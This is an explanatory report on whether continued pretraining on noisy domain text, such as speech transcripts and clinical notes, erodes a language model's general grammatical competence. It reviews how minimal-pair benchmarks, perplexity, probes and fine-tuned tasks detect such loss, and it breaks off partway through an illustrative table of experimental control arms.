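# Continued pretraining on noisy, domain-specific text and its effect on a language model's general linguistic competence

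## Continued pretraining, noisy text and linguistic competence

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of general text. Developers who need a model for one field often resume this training on text from that field, such as transcripts of phone calls, clinical notes, social-media posts or software discussions, which is called continued pretraining. Much of this text is noisy, because speech recognition software gets words wrong, doctors abbreviate, and conversations and online posts don't read like edited prose. A model may get better at predicting such text but lose some of its general command of the language. Experiments are needed to establish whether this happens and how to detect it.

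Continued pretraining on noisy text sometimes reduces a model's general linguistic competence, but the losses vary widely between models, and the findings depend partly on how researchers measure them. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, trained 16 models further on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that developers write around their code, then tested them on SuperGLUE, a collection of English understanding tasks. Changes in score ranged from a 5.6-point fall to a 7.1-point rise and averaged zero. Five of the seven models that fill in gaps in a text scored lower, while eight of the nine that predict the next word scored higher. Most of these differences were too uneven across tasks to be decisive.

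Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021), in *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, concluded that a model trained on speech transcripts "vastly loses its understanding of dependency relations", the links between words such as a verb and its subject. Their evidence was that the model scored 31.4 for correctly recovering these links, against 34.9 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had also been trained further, on typed chat, so the 3.5-point gap doesn't show how much either model had lost from their shared starting point.

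### Predicting words

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the right answers are already in the text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the training procedure hides some of them. For each hidden token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the true token slightly more probable.

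In masked-word prediction, the model predicts hidden tokens scattered through the text, using the words on both sides. Given "The dogs in my bedroom ___ asleep", it can use both "dogs" and "asleep". Models of this type are encoders. BERT, the best-known early encoder, was trained with 15% of its tokens hidden, and the newer ModernBERT with 30%. In next-word prediction, the model can use only the preceding words, here "The dogs in my bedroom", to predict what follows. Models of this type, such as GPT-2 and Llama, are decoders.

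Both objectives reduce to one number, the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the next-word loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The masked-word loss is the same kind of average, taken over only the hidden positions, with every visible token as context. A low loss means the model gave high probability to the actual words. Perplexity, the more familiar measure, is $e^L$, so lower is also better.

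Neither objective targets grammar specifically. A model learns that "are" fits after "The dogs in my bedroom" because that pattern makes text easier to predict, and it learns facts, spelling, comma placement and tone for the same reason. Further training on different text can therefore shift all of these at once.

### What continued pretraining changes and what it keeps

Continued pretraining starts from a pretrained model's weights and trains them on new text with the same objective. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as an update on new unlabelled text that tries to preserve broad linguistic competence. The tokenizer usually stays the same, because the model has learned a vector for each token and a new vocabulary would discard many of them. Peña and Herbold kept each model's published tokenizer for continued pretraining and built new ones only for models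 they trained from random weights.

Continued pretraining uses different text and a new schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. The rate typically falls towards the end of initial pretraining. Continued pretraining raises it again over a short warm-up, to a peak the experimenter chooses, and then lets it decline. Peña and Herbold warmed up over 5% of the steps to a peak of 0.00001. An influential earlier study used a peak of 0.0005, fifty times higher, with larger batches of text per step. Continued pretraining can therefore disturb a model to very different degrees in different experiments.

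*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term domain-adaptive pretraining, which means continuing to pretrain a model on text from one field to improve its performance there. The study used RoBERTa, an encoder originally trained on 160 gigabytes of text, and continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, with one pass through each dataset. The benefit was sometimes large, but it varied by task. The score for classifying why one computer science paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 75.4, while the score for sorting news by topic did not change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) traces the current practice of pretraining in several stages back to this line of work.

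In an appendix to their 2020 study, Gururangan and colleagues also reported an early measurement of how much continued pretraining harms a model's performance on general text. They recorded the loss on the new domain and on a sample of general text similar to RoBERTa's original training material. The unadapted model had a loss of 1.19 on the general sample.

| Text used for continued pretraining | Loss on that domain, before | Loss on that domain, after | Loss on general text, after (1.19 before) |
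|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 | 0.99 | 1.63 |
| Computer science papers | 1.63 | 1.34 | 1.82 |
| News | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 | 1.93 | 2.07 |

All four models predicted general text less well after adaptation. The reviews model's perplexity rose from about 3.3 to 7.9, but this large rise is hard to interpret. Gururangan and colleagues noted that reviews are much shorter than documents in the other domains, and cautioned that comparing loss across domains can be a noisy way to measure even how similar the domains are. The loss also averages over every hidden token, including names, topic words and punctuation. A model adapted to reviews about batteries and delivery times will give low probability to the words of a history article, but it may handle the article's grammar as well as before.

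Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of previously learned abilities when it is trained on something else. It happens because the new training changes weights that the old abilities depend on. *Beyond Static Models* calls it the main risk of continued pretraining.

### One sentence in four forms

Writers use "noisy" for text that departs from edited prose in unrelated ways. An invented sentence helps to distinguish these ways. ASR stands for automatic speech recognition, the software that turns audio into text.

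| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Edited prose | I did look at the report, but I don't know whether Leicester has replied. |
| Careful transcript | I did, um, I did look at the report, but I don't, I don't know if Leicester's replied. |
| ASR transcript with every word right | i did um i did look at the report but i don't i don't know if leicester's replied |
| ASR transcript with recognition errors | i did um i didn't look at report but i don't i don't you if less time replied |

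Careful transcripts contain spoken grammar that edited prose usually leaves out. Speakers restart, repeat themselves and fill pauses, and many use forms such as "they was" that a copy editor would change. Most of this variation, including restarts and dialect forms, follows patterns that a model can learn, and there is good evidence that transcribed speech can teach grammar. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that small encoders trained on 30 million words of transcribed speech to children came close in syntax to standard models with over ten times the parameters and a thousand times the data. Those encoders were trained from scratch, so the result doesn't show whether training on speech displaces what a model has already learned from books and web pages.

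The clean ASR transcript has the same words as the careful transcript but no capitals, commas or full stops. The call transcripts that Kumar and colleagues used also had no punctuation. Many newer ASR systems add punctuation, though with mistakes.

The last row adds recording errors, words that nobody said. Two of them, "did" becoming "didn't" and "Leicester" becoming "less time", are mistakes that Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) report in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. They ran a current open-source system on about five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young British men and checked the output by hand. They quote the change of "know" to "you" from an earlier study by Harrington. The missing "the" is also typical, since more than half of the words the system dropped were function words.

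The standard measure of such damage is the word error rate. It compares the ASR transcript with a human reference transcript of $N$ words and counts substitutions ($S$), deletions ($D$) and insertions ($I$):

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

The spoken sentence has 18 words. Its faulty transcript contains three substitutions, one deletion and one insertion (because "less time" replaces one word with two), so the error rate is 5/18, or 28%. Real transcripts are seldom that bad now. Harrington and colleagues report an error rate of about 4.4% for the leading systems on a public leaderboard, with roughly 2% on speech read aloud and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. The best systems of 2005 had error rates of 20 to 30% on spontaneous speech. Kumar and colleagues' 2021 transcripts averaged 18.4%. Results from older transcripts may therefore overstate the errors a model would encounter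 in transcripts made today.

Word error rate is also a poor measure of how much grammar a transcript preserves, because it counts every error equally. If "I did look at the report" is transcribed as "I didn't look at report", the change to "didn't" reverses the meaning but is grammatical, while the missing "the" is ungrammatical but leaves the meaning clear. In the British recordings, 88.5% of substitutions changed the speaker's meaning, yet about half made sense in context. Recognition software predicts likely word sequences, and sometimes it corrects the speaker's grammar. Harrington and colleagues found "for long time" transcribed as "for a long time".

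Evidence from Romanian supports the same conclusion. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, trained small models from scratch on captions of children's videos, nearly all of them automatic. The models' accuracy on grammatical contrasts rose by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in caption text. The captions had a word error rate of 4.0% when compared with a native speaker's transcription of 40 one-minute samples. They gave the wrong person, number or gender for only nine (1.0%) of the 864 words in those samples that carry grammatical agreement. The rate of grammatical errors therefore need not match the rate of misheard words, though these captions were fairly clean and transcripts from a noisy call centre might be much worse.

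Speech recognition errors can affect test results as well as training text. *GSLM2* (2026) studies models that learn language directly from audio and compares them with models trained on automatic transcripts of up to six million hours of conversation. Some of its tests also transcribed generated speech with recognition software before scoring it, and the paper warns that these scores may reflect mistakes by the speech tools as well as the language model.

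People also call low-quality content noise, but the table omits it because it has nothing to do with how a sentence is written down. A post can be perfectly spelled and punctuated and still be worthless. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) tested whether continued pretraining on junk posts from Twitter/X causes lasting decline in four cognitive functions, using models trained on control posts for comparison. A decline could come from what the posts are about and how shallowly they treat it, so it would tell us little about the effect of missing commas or misheard words.

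### Grammar apart from knowledge and reasoning

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, separate formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, the use of language to get things done in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" rather than "is", and that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence draws on knowledge of facts, logical reasoning, keeping track of a story and working out what other people believe. In this report, general linguistic competence means command of grammar and sentence meaning that does not depend on one field's subject matter or style, which is close to formal competence.

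Mahowald and colleagues base the division on evidence from the human brain. People with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and do arithmetic, and brain areas that respond to sentences show little activity during arithmetic. The researchers warn against inferring that a system thinks well because it writes fluently, or that it has a poor grasp of language because it reasons badly.

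The two kinds of ability also require different amounts of training data. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on one million to one billion words. The models needed only 10 to 100 million words to encode most of the syntactic and semantic features tested, but far more to acquire commonsense knowledge. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order in OLMo 2, a newer decoder model. It passed 80% on BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammatical contrasts, within its first 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about what a person with a false belief would think. Its grammar score did not fall as training continued. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that linguistic competence levels off at around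 5 to 7 billion parameters, whereas factual knowledge keeps growing with model size.

Continued pretraining could therefore plausibly erode one kind of ability and spare the other. A model adapted to clinical notes might forget which river runs through which capital but still match verbs to their subjects. The reverse is also possible, since a model could learn odd agreement patterns from bad transcripts but retain its knowledge of geography.

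However, grammar does not seem to occupy a single, separate part of the model. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the circuit behind each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit is the smallest part of the network that can do the task when the rest is disabled. Circuits for grammatical tasks shared little with circuits for reasoning and factual tasks, but they also shared little with one another. Grammatical tasks may still have some mechanisms in common, because a circuit for one did better on other grammatical tasks than on reasoning and factual ones. If grammar is spread out in this way, further training could damage a model's handling of one construction but not of similar ones, and an average over many constructions might hide the damage.

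A loss in one ability poorly predicts a loss in another, as figures for models adapted to programming code show. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) scores forgetting by category in the Qwen2.5 Coder models, which came from continued pretraining of general models. Forgetting was greater for knowledge questions than for language in the 14-billion-parameter model (13.7 versus 8.6), but smaller in the 32-billion-parameter model (3.8 versus 7.4).

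SuperGLUE alone cannot distinguish a loss of linguistic competence from a loss of knowledge or reasoning. Its tasks include answering yes-or-no questions, choosing the likelier cause of an event and deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, and a model with sound grammar can fail any of them because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. Peña and Herbold recorded a fall of 5.6 points for the larger version of ModernBERT, but the overall score does not show which ability declined.

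## Tests of linguistic competence and what each detects

A test of grammar has to hold knowledge and reasoning constant. Minimal pairs come closest to doing this, while SuperGLUE does not. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Knowing who Tim is doesn't help a model choose between them, so a model that gives the second sentence a higher probability has most likely got the grammar wrong. The other common tests are broader or less direct: perplexity on general text, tasks for which researchers first train the model on labelled examples, and probes, which are small classifiers that extract grammatical information from the model's internal activity.

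### Minimal pairs

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard English collection of minimal pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena such as subject-verb agreement. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, but individuals agreed only 88.6% of the time, so 100% is not a realistic target. GPT-2 scored 81.5%.

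Scoring a model requires no further training. For a decoder, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and checks which total is higher. Over a set $D$ of pairs, where $s^+$ is the acceptable sentence and $s^-$ the unacceptable one,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s^+,\,s^-)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\log P(s^+) > \log P(s^-)\right].$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives 50%.

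The table uses invented numbers to show how this measure and perplexity can give different results. It compares a base checkpoint (the model before continued pretraining) with two possible adapted models (the model afterwards). Entries are natural log-probabilities, with each word as one token, so −1.5 for "are" means a probability of 0.22.

| Model | "The dogs in my bedroom" | "are" | "is" | "asleep" | Total with "are" | Total with "is" | Perplexity of the correct sentence |
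|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | −22.0 | −1.5 | −5.0 | −4.5 | −28.0 | −31.5 | 55 |
| Adapted model A | −28.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −35.0 | −38.0 | 148 |
| Adapted model B | −18.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −24.5 | −24.0 | 33 |

Model A's perplexity on the sentence is nearly three times the base checkpoint's, perhaps because dogs and bedrooms seldom came up in its new training text. But it still assigns "are" about 20 times the probability of "is", so it passes the test. Model B predicts the sentence better than the base checkpoint but fails the test, because it now assigns the ungrammatical version a slightly higher probability. Its perplexity is still lower than the base checkpoint's because perplexity averages over all seven tokens, and its better predictions of the other words outweigh its worse prediction of the verb.

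Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the acceptable sentence. In model A, the gap between the two sentences' scores shrinks from 3.5 to 3.0, and it could shrink to 0.1 without changing accuracy. For their Romanian benchmark, Popa and colleagues therefore supplement accuracy with a score margin, which is the acceptable sentence's score minus the other's. The average margin can show the preference weakening before any answer changes.

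Some researchers compare only the probability of the critical word, such as "are" or "is", after the same opening. This removes the influence of later words. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model could get "The cats are numerous" right because "are numerous" is more common than "is numerous". They found that comparing critical words and comparing whole sentences gave broadly similar averages but sometimes differed on particular phenomena.

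### When a preference changes for reasons other than grammar

A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on whether it is well formed. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express this as a sum over possible messages $m$ and over whether the speaker realized the message grammatically ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$):

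$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

If both sentences in a pair convey the same message, the message's probability, $P(m)$, affects them equally, and the grammatical sentence should get the higher probability. If the messages differ, the ungrammatical sentence can get a higher probability because its message is more likely. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

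Continued pretraining changes which messages are likely. Clinical notes nearly always concern a single patient. After training on them, a model might raise the probability of "The patients is asleep" above that of "The patients are asleep", because the first differs by only one small error from the common sentence "The patient is asleep". It would then fail a pair that it used to pass, although its knowledge of agreement might be intact. Well-matched pairs reduce this problem but can't remove it, since changing even one word usually shifts the meaning a little.

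Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, as expected if the message they share affects both. Probability was poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without the pairing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, no scoring formula exceeded 0.75, even though the same models chose correctly in about 80% of pairs. A drop in the probability of grammatical sentences is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model has lost grammatical competence.

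One common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. It subtracts the log-probability that the words would have from their frequencies alone, then divides by the number of tokens:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\log P(s) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\right).$$

This correction can change whether a model passes. Suppose "is" occurs twice as often as "are" in the text that supplies the frequencies. The correction then subtracts 0.69 more from the score of the "is" sentence, and model B, which failed by 0.5, passes. Popa and colleagues use SLOR throughout and estimate the frequencies for their own models from each model's training data. A researcher comparing a model before and after adaptation should use one frequency table for both versions, because otherwise the correction itself could change the score.

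### Scoring encoder models

An encoder doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence in the way that a decoder does. The usual substitute, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) applied to BLiMP, is the pseudo-log-likelihood. The researcher makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid s_{\setminus t}),$$

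where $s_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ hidden. An agreement error now counts more than once. With "is" in the sentence, the encoder finds "is" improbable after "dogs", and it also finds "dogs" improbable before "is".

A sentence's pseudo-perplexity is the exponential of the negative average of this score over its tokens. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) illustrates the scoring with "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". If BERT's averages were −0.8 and −6.0, the pseudo-perplexities would be about 2 and 400, and BERT would pass because the grammatical sentence has the lower value. These values are not comparable with a decoder's perplexity because the encoder uses words on both sides of each gap.

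This method can overestimate the probability of rare words that the tokenizer splits. BERT's tokenizer breaks "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and any one piece is easy to guess from the other two. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, fix this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. They compared this rule with the original and with one that hides the whole word. The choice changed BLiMP scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points in the four models they tested. BERT-large scored 85.0 under their rule and 82.6 when they hid whole words. Two studies may therefore report BLiMP scores for the same encoder that differ by a couple of points before any adaptation.

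An encoder's BLiMP score also depends on how words are masked in training. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, trained encoders from scratch on the British National Corpus, a balanced collection of written and spoken English. Masking whole words rather than separate pieces lowered the BLiMP score from 83.4 to 80.1. They attribute the drop to the scoring method, which uses partly masked words that were absent from training. Switching an encoder to whole-word masking during continued pretraining could lower its BLiMP score for the same reason, though their experiment does not show by how much.

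### Sampling error and templated pairs

A model's accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For one BLiMP set of 1,000 pairs at 80% accuracy, this is about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points. For two such models with independent errors, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.8 points.

The base checkpoint and the adapted model face the same pairs, however, so a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose the model loses 60 pairs it used to get right and gains 30 it used to get wrong. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the fall is $(b-c)/n$, or 3.0 points, and its standard error is

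$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.94 \text{ points}.$$

The fall is more than three standard errors. If the researcher ignored the pairing, it would be only about 1.6 and easy to dismiss.

Pooling all 67,000 pairs gives a standard error of 0.15 points at 80% accuracy, which is too small because it assumes that each pair gives independent evidence about the model's grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that the examples in a templated set all have essentially the same structure. If continued pretraining disrupts the model's handling of that structure, hundreds of answers may change together. Because a thousand pairs measure one construction precisely but provide little evidence about others, the number of sets is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the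 number of pairs.

Some BLiMP sets also test less than their names imply. Four of the six sets for subject-verb agreement put the verb right after its subject, so a model can succeed by knowing which two words commonly occur together. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained simple models that predict from short sequences of words or word classes on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa, a small encoder. On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of the simple models beat BabyBERTa. An adapted model could lose some of its ability to connect distant words with little change in its score on such sets. The sets with a noun between subject and verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake", test that ability more directly. GPT-2 did 22 points worse when the intervening noun was of the opposite number to the subject.

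Popa and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results. They draw 10,000 samples of the pairs within each phenomenon and also resample their five training runs, matching runs by random seed when comparing two conditions. Resampling the runs accounts for chance variation between them, which the formulas above leave out. But every sample contains the same 50 phenomena, so the intervals describe those phenomena and not Romanian grammar as a whole.

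### Uneven learning in ordinary pretraining

Scores can vary widely between constructions, which an average doesn't show. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) trained models of 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The models trained in the ordinary way scored 93 to 95% on agreement between determiners and nouns ("that chair", not "that chairs"), but only 60 to 63% on islands, the parts of a sentence from which English speakers can't move a question word.

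Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text for 20 epochs. The model averaged 74.8% on BLiMP but scored below 50% on nine of the individual test sets. Its lowest score, 20.9%, was on the set that tests whether "only" is in the right place to permit "ever", as in "Only the guests that Mark knows have ever complained". A score that low means the model consistently favours the wrong sentence. If later training weakens that bias, the score will rise towards 50% without the model having learned the rule.

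Larger models and more training data do not reliably fix these failures. Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, averaged 84.2% but scored at chance on two of the difficult sets. One of these sets has sentences like "It's himself that Mark blamed", where the reflexive comes before the name it refers to. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a GPT-2 model on up to 10 billion tokens of web text, accuracy on this set rose early in training and then gradually declined, even though the text was randomly sampled from the same corpus throughout, with no change of domain or added noise. So a drop in accuracy on such a set after adaptation is not by itself a sign that the new data caused harm.

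A small change in the training text can also greatly change accuracy on individual test sets. Renduchintala and Bhatia replaced 1% of the web text with synthetic documents containing one target construction. Accuracy rose to 69.4% on the "only" set and from 37.2% to 78.9% on the reflexive set. About 30 example sentences were enough to raise reflexive accuracy to 72.3%. In continued pretraining, the presence or absence of a rare construction in the domain text could plausibly have a similar effect.

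Renduchintala and Bhatia also trained a control model on data that included 1% synthetic text targeting no particular construction. Compared with the model trained on web text alone, it scored 10.8 points lower on one set of quantifier sentences and 11.3 points higher on another set involving "only". These shifts are many times the sampling error of a single set, but the average over all 67 sets barely moved. The differences between the two models vary so much across sets that their average has a standard error of about half a point, more than double the estimate from pooling the pairs as independent. The paper gives one score per model, so the shifts may come from chance variation in training as well as from the added text. In either case, selecting the few sets that fell furthest after adaptation will nearly always make the loss look large.

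### Perplexity on general text

A researcher can measure forgetting by comparing the perplexity of the base checkpoint and the adapted model on general text that neither has trained on. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Both models need the same tokenizer for this comparison, because a tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces produces more tokens, many of them easy to predict. Continued pretraining usually keeps the base model's tokenizer.

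Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it covers everything that occurs in real text, including constructions that no benchmark tests. A rise means that the model has become worse at predicting that kind of text, but it doesn't identify which words are responsible. If 5% of the tokens in a news sample belong to names, and adaptation lowers the log-probability of each by 2, the average loss rises by 0.1 and perplexity by about 10%, without any change in the model's grammar. Line breaks can also distort perplexity.

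Perplexity can also miss a loss of grammatical competence, because grammatical contrasts often depend on a few tokens or on rare constructions. Warstadt and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on growing amounts of Wikipedia text. Average perplexity dropped from 595 with 125,000 training tokens to 53 with 64 million. Over the range of sizes they tested, each doubling of the data added about 6 points of accuracy on agreement between reflexives and their subjects but less than half a point on syntactic islands. Since perplexity can improve steadily with almost no progress on one part of grammar, an adapted model could likewise lose such a construction without a visible rise in perplexity.

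If the general text comes from the base checkpoint's training data, the checkpoint may predict it well partly from memory, in which case part of the later rise in prediction error will come from forgetting memorized passages. Gururangan and colleagues used text similar to RoBERTa's original training material, so their figures describe how far each adapted model had moved from that mixture.

### Fine-tuned tasks

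CoLA uses sentences that linguists have published as examples of acceptable and unacceptable English, about 10,000 in all. The researcher adds a small classifier to the model and fine-tunes it, which means training the whole network on labelled sentences, here 8,551 of them. The model then labels new sentences one at a time. Researchers usually score the labels with the Matthews correlation, which compares correct decisions (true positives $TP$ and true negatives $TN$) with wrong ones (false positives $FP$ and false negatives $FN$):

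$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives every sentence the same label scores 0 by convention.

GLUE combines CoLA with other sentence-level tasks, such as judging sentiment, recognizing paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE is a later, harder collection. Each benchmark scores its tasks separately and averages the results into an overall score. A lower score means that the adapted model did worse on those tasks after fine-tuning. BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical papers, scores lower than BERT on CoLA. This doesn't establish whether its grammar was worse before fine-tuning because, as Warstadt and colleagues point out, the score can't distinguish what a model already knew from what it learned from the labelled sentences.

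Fine-tuning can hide a loss of linguistic competence by repairing it. An adapted model may relearn what it lost from the labelled sentences, which are mostly edited English and number in the hundreds of thousands for some tasks. Samuel and colleagues' results indicate how much fine-tuning can teach. They fine-tuned a network with random weights, and it averaged 68.5 on four GLUE tasks, against 88.2 for their pretrained model. On sentiment it reached 82.2, against 92.7. On BLiMP, which involves no fine-tuning, the random network scored 50.0, which is chance level.

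A model may also reach its answers by a shortcut that needs little grammar. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Two of Samuel and colleagues' models scored 64.4 and 60.5 on HANS, but 85.1 and 85.2 on the ordinary version of the task. GLUE includes only the ordinary version, so it would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

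Fine-tuning can also create an apparent loss. Small tasks allow few updates, so the result depends heavily on the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Sometimes a run fails and the model gives every item the same label. If four CoLA runs score 0.60 and a fifth fails with 0, the average is 0.48, which looks like a serious loss of grammar. Reporting every run reveals the failure, and reporting the median at least keeps it from distorting the score. Samuel and colleagues found milder variation of this kind across five runs of their pretrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a small paraphrase task and 0.1 to 0.3 on a far larger inference task. They left out the Winograd tasks, one of which is in SuperGLUE. These tasks involve working out what a pronoun refers to, and unless researchers reformulate them, models can't beat the trivial strategy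 of always giving the most common answer.

Small test sets add more noise. COPA, the SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, has only 100 validation questions, so at 65% accuracy its standard error is nearly 5 points. Noise in one such task can noticeably shift an average over eight tasks.

### Probes

A probe tests whether grammatical information is present in a model's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each word. The researcher freezes the model, so that its weights cannot change, and trains a small classifier on these vectors. The structural probe, a well-known design, looks for the tree that a sentence's dependency relations form. It learns a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distance between two word vectors match the number of links separating the words in the tree:

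$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}.$$

The researcher reconstructs a tree from these distances and reports the share of correct links. Kumar and colleagues' scores for recovering dependency links are broadly this kind of evidence. A drop in the score means that the structure is harder for the classifier to extract. The model may have lost the information, or may now store it in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

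Freezing the model prevents training on the test task from restoring lost competence, but the probe, a classifier that reads the model's representations, still learns from labels. In Samuel and colleagues' experiments, probes for tasks such as identifying parts of speech averaged 73.1 on a network with random weights and 95.3 on the pretrained one. Much of a probe's score can therefore come from the probe's own training.

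A model may also encode information without using it to predict words. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the probes' scores predicted overall BLiMP accuracy to a statistically significant degree, and the structural probe's scores explained only about 5% of the variation between models. Among individual phenomena, probe scores significantly predicted accuracy only for agreement between reflexives and their antecedents, and only for two of the probes. A control probe that recovered word meaning instead of syntax significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so an isolated correlation may be spurious.

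They also examined individual sentences from four difficult sets, checking whether the structural probe found the link most relevant to the contrast, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, for most models, one succeeded and the other failed about 40 to 60% of the time, which is roughly how often two unrelated coin tosses would differ.

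This is good evidence against using a probe score as a substitute for minimal pairs. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because Agarwal and colleagues compared different models and did not follow any model through further training. Probe accuracy and minimal-pair accuracy might still fall together within one model, but a researcher would have to measure both to find out.

Tests can give conflicting results even when the models differ in only one respect. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) trained an encoder to fill in gaps in a passage while also giving it a second text, which was a paraphrase of the passage half the time and an unrelated text otherwise. They then removed the second text and compared the encoder with one trained normally. The table shows their results alongside the earlier comparison of masking methods.

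| Change in training | GLUE tasks | Probes | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding whole words instead of word pieces | 88.2 → 88.4 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 83.4 → 80.1 |
| Adding paraphrases, half of them replaced by unrelated text | 82.2 → 82.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 82.9 → 81.3 |

The rows use different GLUE averages and different probes, so only changes within a row are meaningful. In the second row, a researcher would have reported better syntax from the probes alone, worse syntax from BLiMP alone, and almost no change from GLUE alone.

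## Experimental designs that separate domain gain from general loss

The simplest experiment tests a model on one domain benchmark and one general benchmark, before and after further training on domain text. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), for example, continued RoBERTa's pretraining on web text about manufacturing, found that GLUE scores fell below RoBERTa's, and treated the drop as a measure of catastrophic forgetting. It also reported that the new model outscored SciBERT, an encoder for scientific text, by an average of 3.6 points. That comparison is weak evidence about forgetting, because SciBERT was trained from scratch on academic papers and never had RoBERTa's general abilities to lose.

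The drop from RoBERTa's own score is better evidence, but it has several possible causes. Continued pretraining restarts the learning-rate schedule, changes the subject and style of the text, and often adds noise such as recognition errors. A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate these causes, so a developer can't tell from it whether lowering the learning rate, choosing other text or paying for better transcripts would help.

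### Adding control arms

To separate the causes, a researcher can train one copy of the base checkpoint on general text, a second on clean text from the domain, and a third on a noisy version of the same domain text. For phone calls, the clean text could be human transcripts and the noisy text ASR transcripts of the same calls. All three copies train with the same number of tokens, learning-rate schedule and batch size.

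The scores in this table are invented, and the domain test is on ASR transcripts.

| Model | General score | Change from the row above | Attributed to | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 80.0 | | | 60 |
| Continued on general text | 79.5 | −0.5 | Training recipe | 60 |
| Continued on clean domain text | 78.5 | −1.0 | Change of domain | 65 |
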